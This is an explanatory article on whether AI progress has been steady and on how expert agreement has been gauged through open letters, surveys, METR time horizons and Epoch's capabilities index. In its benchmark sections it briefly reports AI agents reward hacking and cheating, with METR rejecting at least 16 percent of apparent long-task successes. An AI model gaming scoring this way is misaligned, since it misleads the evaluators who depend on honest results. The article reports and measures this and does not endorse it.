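# Is AI research advancing steadily, and how has expert agreement about its effects on society been measured?

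## What does the claim of a consensus say, and where does it come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of research that tries to build machines for tasks that otherwise take human intelligence, such as recognizing speech or translating a text. Governments, companies and the public often ask experts how fast the field is moving and what it will do to society. Evidence about what the experts think comes mostly from surveys, in which researchers count the answers of a defined group, and from signed statements. In one such statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), leading AI researchers wrote that there was "a broad consensus that AI research is progressing steadily" and that AI's impact on society was likely to increase.

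### The letter of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute is a think tank, founded in 2014, that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies. It published the letter after a four-day conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico (*AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). The organizers brought AI builders together with economists, lawyers and ethicists to look for research that would increase the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls, and they kept the press out. Galef announced the letter in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) on January 11, six days after the conference ended.

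The letter has no byline. *AI Magazine* reprinted it at the end of the year, and the journal's record credits the first ten people on the list of signatories as authors. All eleven members of the conference's scientific committee signed. So did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three pioneers of the neural-network methods behind most current AI, as well as the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The count stood at nearly 7,000 when the magazine went to press and has since reached 11,251. That total includes people from outside AI research. In a note to the printed version of *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the magazine's editor reported that signatories described themselves as computer scientists, artists, filmmakers and health-care professionals.

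To support the claim, the signatories wrote that AI researchers had concentrated over the previous twenty years on "intelligent agents", systems that perceive their surroundings and act in them, and had adopted methods from probability and statistics. This brought AI closer to fields such as control theory and neuroscience. Shared theory, more data and faster computers then led to successes on separate tasks, including image classification, machine translation and legged robots. The signatories expected AI's impact to grow because, once a capability is in commercial use, even a small improvement is worth a large sum, which attracts investment in further improvement.

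All of this concerns the technology, not how many researchers agree. The signatories cited no survey. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the longer paper that accompanied the letter, repeats the sentence word for word. It cites more than eighty works, but none to support the claim of a consensus.

They acknowledged, though, that the agreement had limits. On the chance of building systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks, they wrote that assessments "vary widely between researchers", though few would confidently call the chance negligible. They also acknowledged disagreement about how AI would affect the economy. They quoted an earlier panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, whose members in 2008–09 had been skeptical overall about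 an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process of machines improving themselves. Sessions at the conference also treated these matters as open, with titles such as "Creating human-level AI: how and when?" and "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The consensus, if it existed, covered a modest proposition and did not extend to human-level AI or to any date.

### Three claims in one sentence

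The sentence about consensus makes three claims, about progress, society and experts, and each could be true while the others are false.

The claim that progress is steady is about what AI systems can do, so the proper evidence is measurements of their abilities from year to year. Researchers' opinions are at best an indirect substitute. "Steadily" could mean without long halts, at a constant rate, or predictably, and the signatories did not say which they meant. Galef, announcing the letter, wrote of "rapid progress", which is a different claim, because a field can advance steadily but slowly, or quickly but in bursts.

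The claim that AI's impact on society is likely to grow is a very safe forecast. The signatories gave no date, size or direction for the impact. The word "impact" covers both cured diseases and lost jobs, and "likely" fits any probability above one half. Little short of a collapse in the use of AI would have proved them wrong. This helps explain why so many people could sign, but it also means we learn little from their agreement. A serious test requires records of how people use AI and what happens to work and output, along with forecasts specific enough to be proved wrong.

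The claim that experts broadly agree is about people's opinions, so testing it requires asking a defined group a fixed question and counting the answers. Such counts are rare in any science. According to *Measuring social consensus* (2024), a scientific consensus is in practice either the view of a committee or what some gatekeeper asserts, and nobody tries to measure opinion across the whole population of scientists. This is a little too strong, since some surveys do attempt it, but it describes the 2015 letter well. Experts can agree and be wrong, and the same work treats the weight of evidence for a theory and the extent of its acceptance as independent things to measure.

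### What a signature is evidence of

If 8,000 people sign a letter, nobody can tell whether they make up 90% of a field or 1% without knowing how many others read it and declined. People can't record disagreement on a petition. Its drafters also settle the text in advance, so someone who is certain that AI's impact will grow and someone who thinks this barely more likely than not sign the same statement. Because signers choose themselves, people who care about the cause or know the organizers are more likely to sign.

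Even people who sign a letter may not agree with its text. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked 143 early signatories why they had signed. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Few had signed because they agreed with most of the letter, and almost none had much hope of a pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University who had also signed in 2015, told them that he "disagreed with almost every line". Many signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public.

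The interviewees were volunteers from a small sample, and the pause letter was far more contentious than the 2015 letter, so the people who signed in 2015 probably agreed with more of what they signed. Every signatory who replied thought the unrestrained speed of AI development was a mistake, so their signatures were fair evidence of that central concern, though poor evidence of their views on the rest of the letter.

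A list of signatures shows that at least those people were willing to support the text in public, which is enough to refute the claim that no serious researcher holds the view. It can also change what researchers believe about one another. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. One stated aim was to create "common knowledge" of experts' concern, meaning that people hold a view and also know that others hold it. A statement can fully achieve that aim without showing what share of the field agrees.

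### "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, comes closer to a measurement because its signers belong to a group of roughly known size. In it, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable systems, warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" such development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, pointed out that they did not ask any company to slow down now. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. On August 2, Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 1,324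 signers, including Ilya Sutskever, who had signed the 2015 letter as a researcher at Google.

On the day of publication, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list, which then had 1,134 signers. They included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of all signers were anonymous. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided similar counts by the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. By his calculation, signers made up 9.8 percent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, or about 4 percent of the three together.

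Observers still called it a consensus. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) opened with the industry "converging on a chilling consensus", and the founder of an AI watchdog group described "such strong consensus" to Nolan. Signatures from 4 percent of staff do not establish a consensus, but they do not show that the other 96 percent were opposed either. The count dates from the first day, many employees may not have seen the text, and the LinkedIn totals include people who have nothing to do with research. Mowshowitz also noted that far more than 4 percent of the best-known people had signed. The signatures are consistent with support from either a small minority or a large majority of staff.

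The statement's wording helped attract signatures. As Mowshowitz explained, the drafters asked for preparation rather than a slowdown, preferred "pacing" to "pause", and left out any full account of the dangers, so that people with quite different fears could sign. He thought this was a worthwhile compromise. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, called it "soft-pedaling". A reader could take "emerging risks" to mean today's security failures, while a signer might mean the replacement of humanity. Vaguer wording attracts more signatures but makes each one weaker evidence of what the signer believes. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were also not defying management by signing, since both companies endorsed the statement and OpenAI, as Axios reported, helped shape its language.

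The 2015 letter's claim of a consensus is testimony from its signatories. They included the presidents of the AAAI and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, who were well placed to judge opinion in their field. "Pacing the Frontier" is evidence that more than a thousand insiders, some of them very senior, want governments to prepare a means of slowing down. Its signers did not claim a consensus among AI researchers. They also wrote that progress might accelerate sharply, whereas the 2015 signatories described it as advancing "steadily".

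A third statement from the same summer shows how a list of signatures can hide differences of opinion. On July 13, 2026, economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, released Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), the signers wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful" within ten years and that the resulting transformation "could" displace jobs on a large scale. BeSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a repost from the newsletter Platformer, compared the roughly 200 signatures with a *Wall Street Journal* survey of sixteen leading economists from the month before. Eight of the sixteen expected no net change in the number of jobs, five expected a net loss and three a net gain. These answers are compatible with the statement, since an economist who expects no net change can still accept that large displacement could happen.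 The survey was tiny, but it let respondents record their disagreement, which a list of signatures does not.

### The vocabulary of surveys

Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024) measured agreement among scientists directly in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*. In June 2023 they invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to rate, on a five-point scale, the single statement that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. They received 6,807 answers. Unlike a petition, the survey went to a known number of people and allowed them to record disagreement.

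A survey's sampling frame is the list of people from whom the researchers draw respondents. The research group AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) since 2016, and according to the group's *FAQ*, the 2023 frame consisted of authors at six publication venues. The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. It was 34 percent for Vickers and colleagues and 15 percent for ESPAI in 2023. A low rate skews the results when the people who answer think differently from those who don't.

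When the answers are numbers or dates, researchers usually report the median, which splits the answers in half, and the interquartile range, which spans the middle half. The range is the better measure of agreement. Suppose a quarter of respondents expect some event by 2030, half by 2040 and three quarters by 2070. The median is 2040 and the interquartile range is 2030 to 2070. Another group could have the same median but a range of 2038 to 2042, and only that group would be close to a consensus.

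A probability forecast assigns a number to an event, such as a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow, so that the forecast can be checked later in a way that "likely" cannot. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI systems, and it gives forecasters something definite to predict. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026, reports forecasts on that benchmark from the institute's standing panel, LEAP. The median expert gave a 50 percent probability that by 2030 an AI system would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more.

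### Who counts as an expert

The institute also asked the same question of superforecasters, who are generalists with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and of members of the public. The superforecasters' median answer was 2028 and the public's was 2037. The answer to what experts expect therefore depends on who counts as an expert.

Surveys and statements about AI have used the word "expert" for at least four kinds of people. Researchers who publish at AI conferences know the methods, though many work on narrow problems far from the most capable systems. Employees of AI companies can see models before release, but they have a financial stake in the outcome. The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" include a recruiter and an account executive as well as chief scientists. Economists study how technologies change work and output, but may know little about what the next model will do.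 Skilled forecasters have a record of accurate predictions, but often no training in AI. Conference researchers are better placed to judge whether research is advancing steadily than how AI will affect employment.

Surveying only a narrow group of specialists also has drawbacks. Vickers and colleagues surveyed scientists across broad fields, partly because people have used the idea of a "true expert" to exclude important voices from scientific debates, and partly because a very narrow group can yield so few respondents that self-selection and echo chambers distort the result. They add that the right breadth depends on the statement being tested. "AI research is progressing steadily" falls largely within one discipline, but a statement about AI's impact on society draws on several, and no list of conference authors or company employees covers them all.

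## Has AI research in fact advanced steadily?

Whether AI research has advanced steadily depends on what "steadily" means. If it means without stalls, one long halt would show that it hasn't. If it means at a constant rate, the answer also depends on the scale, since the same results can form a straight line on one scale and a steep curve on another. If it means predictably, the test is whether extending the earlier trend would have come close to what happened next.

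### The AI winters and after

AI research has stalled before, at least in its funding. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that no part of the field had had the impact its founders promised, and the government withdrew support from most university groups. DARPA, the US military's research agency, cut its spending on open-ended AI work in the same decade. Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, but companies found them expensive to maintain and unreliable outside narrow cases. The market for the specialized computers that ran many of these systems collapsed in 1987, and DARPA cut back again. Historians call these periods of reduced funding AI winters.

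AI research continued through the funding cuts of the AI winters. In 1988 Judea Pearl published a book that helped bring probability into mainstream AI, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten postal codes. Both lines of work led to the successes that the 2015 signatories cited. Nobody tracked progress by a common measure at the time, so it is hard to say how much the winters slowed research.

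The signatories were writing about the previous twenty years, which begin just after the second winter. The strongest progress came at the end of that period. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in the leading image-recognition contest. Its error rate was about 15 percent, compared with 26 percent for the next-best entry. Neural networks then became the dominant method in speech recognition, translation and the game of Go, and later the basis of large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text. No funding collapse has interrupted this progress. "Without stalls" is therefore an accurate description of the years since about 2012, though not of the field's whole history.

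### The length of tasks that AI can complete

Judging whether the rate is constant requires a series of measurements on a single scale. METR publishes one of the two best-known series, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. For most tasks, METR uses the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools and a program that lets it act in many steps, then attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring rather than doing the task. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer.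 The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 percent chance of success.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also averages over very different kinds of tasks. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

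By February 2026 the best horizon was several times longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. METR's first estimate was about 14.5 hours, before it corrected a statistical error in March. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The series is therefore of little use for ranking the stronger models of late 2026.

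METR describes the trend by its doubling time. If H0 is the horizon at the start, d the doubling time and t the time elapsed, then:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, each year; a doubling time of four months gives a factor of 8. A horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every seven months reaches 3.3 hours after one year, 10.8 after two and 35 after three, so the yearly gains are about 2, 7 and 25 hours. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, this growth is a straight line. Two observers could therefore agree on the facts while one calls the growth steady because the doubling time is constant and the other calls it explosive because each year's gain is much larger than the last.

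METR compared several curves for models from 2019 to March 2025 and found that constant doubling fitted much better than either a straight line in hours or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. More recent estimates suggest that the doubling time has shortened. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put it at 196.5 days over the whole period but 130.8 days from 2023 on, or 3.6-fold and 6.9-fold growth a year. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks, since METR's earlier set gave 165.3 days for the period since 2023, or about 4.6-fold growth a year. Metavert reports a current fit of 129 days with a 95 percent confidence interval of 104 to 158, so even with one set of tasks, growth could be anywhere from 5-fold to 11-fold a year.

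### Epoch's index and the speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, publishes the other series, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It created the index to address a problem it found with benchmarks, which tend to saturate within one to three years. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes them, and scores on a new benchmark are on a new scale.

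The index combines the benchmarks' separate scales into one. Many models have taken several benchmarks, and Epoch AI uses these overlaps to estimate the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model at the same time. It requires at least four results for each model. Epoch AI gives the formula for a companion index of mathematics questions, which works in a similar way. The chance that model i answers question j correctly is σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j)), where θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, a_j is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. If a_j is 1, a model whose ability is two units above the difficulty has an 88 percent chance.

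The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 160 means nothing alone, but a change in the slope does mean that progress has become faster or slower. These are some of the models that held the record on release, with the scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026:

| Released | Model | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 |
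| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

The record rose by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4. That could be a real pause or just noise, since the 90 percent interval around GPT-4's score runs from 121 to 130. The later speedup is much larger than the noise. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to the record-setting models with and without this ability. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the others.

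Epoch AI had earlier found a similar change with a somewhat different date, placing a 90 percent acceleration of the index in April 2024 and a 40 percent acceleration of METR's horizon in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) then compared eight kinds of curve on four measures. The researchers fitted each curve to the earlier part of the data, checked how well it predicted the later part, and repeated this with progressively more data in the earlier part. On three measures (the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon and the mathematics index), a single straight line from 2023 did worse than two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that bend upward did nearly as well, so the researchers could not determine a precise growth rate.

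The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no speed-up. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained models for such conditions, but there was also only about a year of earlier data, which makes a change harder to detect. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. These subjects suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results and which companies have used far more since 2024. Abilities that are harder to check may not have improved as quickly.

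A more basic objection is that ability has no natural unit. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. People also design benchmarks with current models in mind, so a shift in what they choose to test could make both the index and the time horizon appear to accelerate. This is a good reason to distrust exact slopes, but it is less persuasive as an explanation for the whole speed-up, because METR measures in hours of human work and uses largely its own tasks. Still, the two series aren't fully independent, because both depend heavily on programming.

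Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon agree closely on the pace of progress. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, the index's gain of 14 points a year equals 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, which almost matches METR's own figure for the period since 2023.

Progress within the reasoning period was fairly predictable. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to record-setting models up to June 2026, gives an index score of 167 for late October, with a 90 percent interval of 164 to 173. On October 23, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place above it. Small differences in score mean little because Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index as data arrive, which can change older models' scores.

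Extrapolations of trends from before the 2024 change underestimate later progress. Extending the line for non-reasoning models to June 2026 gives a record of about 144, but the actual record was 162.5. METR's time horizon also grew faster than its old trend. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes, a seven-month doubling time gives about 4 hours for February 2026, and even a four-month doubling time gives only 6.5. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. METR's change of tasks in January may explain part of that gap, and a single model can be well above a trend, but the gap is large. Progress has been predictable for a year or two at a time, until a new training method changed its rate.

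### The falling price of a given score

AI also advances when the same ability becomes cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47 percent each quarter. At that rate, the cost falls to about one-thirteenth of its starting level in a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

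Whether prices fall steadily also depends on what one holds fixed. When a model first reaches a given level of performance, the price of that level falls about 75-fold a year, but two years later it falls only 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. The average rate of decline stays high because models keep reaching new levels. That average also varies by subject, from 7–10-fold a year for games to 16–19-fold for mathematics.

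Estimates from other researchers are further apart. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one that ranges from 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another that found 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.23-fold on a second. Prices are certainly falling, but the 13-fold figure is an average over particular tests. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr objected that AI companies lose money, so investors cover part of the cost. That probably affects the level of prices more than the trend. If investors went from paying nothing to paying nine tenths of the cost, the price would fall tenfold once, whereas the fall on GPQA Diamond was more than 700-fold.

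### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI systems take over part of AI research, they could shorten the doubling time further, and progress would stop being steady even on a logarithmic scale. The most direct evidence is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, which estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 percent to 35 percent.

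In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. At that modest level of success, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. The data come from real work inside a laboratory, but researchers decide which tasks to hand over, and the mix may have changed between the two dates.

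But the figures do not show that the rate itself is rising, because they cover only two dates and detecting a change in rate takes at least three. A higher success rate also does not necessarily mean faster research. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. When agents speed up only some tasks, the remaining ones limit how fast the research can go. If agents did half of a researcher's work instantly and left the other half unchanged, the research would go only twice as fast. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

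If the feedback were already strong, public measures of AI progress should bend upward. Epoch AI's index had not done so through August 2026. A straight line fit the scores of the record-setting reasoning models well, and no model released in the two months after Claude Fable 5 scored higher. OpenAI's agents may still be contributing a good deal to progress, since the company might need their help just to keep the pace as problems get harder. The data can't yet distinguish this from weak feedback.

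### How far to trust the benchmarks

All of this evidence except OpenAI's figures depends on benchmarks, which can understate or overstate progress. They understate it once models score near the maximum. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning unfamiliar games, so later models have almost no room to improve on either. Scores can overstate progress if the questions were in a model's training data, because the model can then do well without the ability the test is supposed to measure. Developers can also train models for a particular test without seeing its questions.

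Some benchmarks are faulty. Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch AI had recently graded four benchmarks and found three of them flawed, and that four others did not come with enough information to grade. Cheating by models also makes results less reliable. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

These faults distort individual scores more than the overall trend. Leakage and cheating could produce a rising trend on their own only if they got worse every year and substantially inflated scores on many different tests. Epoch AI's index includes some scores reported by developers, who may pick the most flattering ones. Epoch AI also runs its own evaluations and gathers results from independent leaderboards, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Leaked answers also can't explain how AI systems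 helped to settle famous mathematical conjectures in 2026, because nobody had solved those problems before.

A stronger objection to the claim of steady progress is that AI abilities improve unevenly. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives the model 170 on a version of the index restricted to mathematics but 164 on one restricted to software, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. Single abilities can also improve suddenly. Mantell and Stewart wrote that the best models went, within six months, from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90 percent of games at the basic difficulty. An average over many such abilities looks much smoother than the individual abilities do. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Anthropic's model of November 2026 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual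 computer work, but far behind them in some important areas. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by factors of a thousand or so, though the horizon also grew exponentially in the other fields it has examined. There is therefore some evidence that AI improves at a similar pace across fields, but much less that it has reached a similar level in each.

### Do the gains carry over to work?

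METR says its tasks are cleaner than real work because they have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and require no knowledge of a company's history or people. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and that an experienced employee might do faster. Agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole rather than with an automatic test.

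Epoch AI ran a more realistic test, using its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six models eleven tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards that apply to employees. The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. Three weeks later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer models, including the two at the top of the index, and none met those standards.

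In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the lengths of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google with the lengths that forecasters had extrapolated from METR's and Epoch AI's data. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

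Naam mostly criticizes the extrapolations, which extend METR's series past the range METR itself considers reliable. A gap in levels is also compatible with steady progress in both settings, because performance in one can rise as fast as in the other while remaining far lower. His second finding is more damaging. If reliable performance on real work is growing more slowly than benchmark performance, then METR's doubling time describes clean tasks, not AI in general. The doubling of OpenAI's success rates since March is evidence against slower growth, but those rates are still below one half, and an employer who needs work to be right four times out of five would learn little from them. A few months of data from two companies are not enough to settle the question.

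### Steady progress on rising budgets

Even perfectly steady progress is a poor guide to the future if what produces it can't continue. Recent progress is partly due to spending on computing power, which has grown exponentially. In Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Josh You estimates that this spending is growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A critic could fairly say that constant improvement has required rapidly rising spending.

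The falling cost of a given score is a partial reply, since a buyer with a fixed budget can also get much better results each year. But companies find the cheaper methods through research and experiments, which also need computing power, so slower spending would probably slow the savings too, though it is unclear by how much. If Anthropic's current annual spending rate of about $40 billion grew 4-fold a year, it would reach $640 billion in two years and more than $2.5 trillion in three. The spending has to slow at some point, and the trends of the past few years can continue after that only if better methods, or the AI systems themselves, compensate for the slowdown.

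## What have surveys of AI researchers found about the pace of progress?

AI researchers have answered surveys about the future of their field for more than fifty years. In most of these surveys, they estimate when machines will match people at everything, or nearly everything, that people do. The answers show how much longer researchers think this will take, but don't measure progress itself. When a survey is repeated, the answers also show whether the expected wait has shrunk by more than the number of years between surveys.

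### The first polls

In 1972 Donald Michie, a founder of AI research in Britain, polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. He asked how long it would take for a computing system to show intelligence at the level of an adult human, with choices from 5 years to more than 50. He reported in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) that hardly anyone chose 5 or 10 years. The rest split roughly evenly among 20 years, 50 years and more than 50, so the median answer was 50 years, or 2022.

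Michie's poll suggests that early AI researchers were less optimistic than their reputation. Only about a third of respondents expected human-level machines within twenty years of 1972. Herbert Simon, another pioneer, had written in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, and people often quote that forecast as if it were typical.

Small conference surveys followed in 2009 and 2011. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), by two Oxford philosophers, reports the first survey to reach several parts of the field. In 2012 and 2013, they sent a short questionnaire to four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI as versatile as a person), members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the hundred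 most cited authors in AI. Of the 549 people invited, 170 answered. The questionnaire defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine able to do most people's jobs no worse than an ordinary person would. The median respondent gave it a 50 percent chance by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2075, and expected machines far beyond human ability within another thirty years.

The median date for a 50 percent chance was 2040 among the AGI conference-goers and 2050 among the most cited authors. The conference-goers supplied 72 of the 170 answers and the most cited authors only 29. The combined date depends on this mix of the four groups, and it leans toward people who had chosen to attend a meeting about human-level machines.

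### How ESPAI works

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI avoids that problem by selecting respondents for having had a paper accepted at certain venues, whatever they think about human-level AI. In 2016 and 2022 it sampled researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes that round as a rerun of the first, with almost all the questions unchanged. For 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that the number of respondents rose from 352 in 2016 to 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

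*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of the method and covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Respondents receive randomly assigned versions of the questions. Because random groups are alike on average, a large difference between their answers must come from the wording rather than the people. Random assignment also keeps the questionnaire short, since nobody has to answer every question.

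Respondents state their forecasts in one of two formats, assigned at random and kept throughout. Half receive fixed probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent and estimate how many years it will take for the chance of an event to reach each one. The other half receive fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimate the probability of the event by each date.

ESPAI also randomly assigns each respondent one of two versions of human-level AI. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which ESPAI defines more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did, exists when machines working without human help can outperform people at "every task" and also cost less. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL.

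Both definitions exclude work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Both also concern feasibility, not adoption, so HLMI could exist while most people still had jobs. Respondents to the HLMI question assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL question ends a series in which respondents first forecast the automation of four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name another that might be among the last to be automated. Respondents have always put FAOL more than sixty years later than HLMI, even though the two definitions seem to describe nearly the same event.

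The survey also covers narrower milestones. The 39 in 2023 included folding laundry, writing simple Python code from a specification, winning the Putnam mathematics competition for undergraduates and installing the wiring in a house. A task counts as "feasible" when one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. Each respondent forecast four tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task. The combined 2023 forecasts gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

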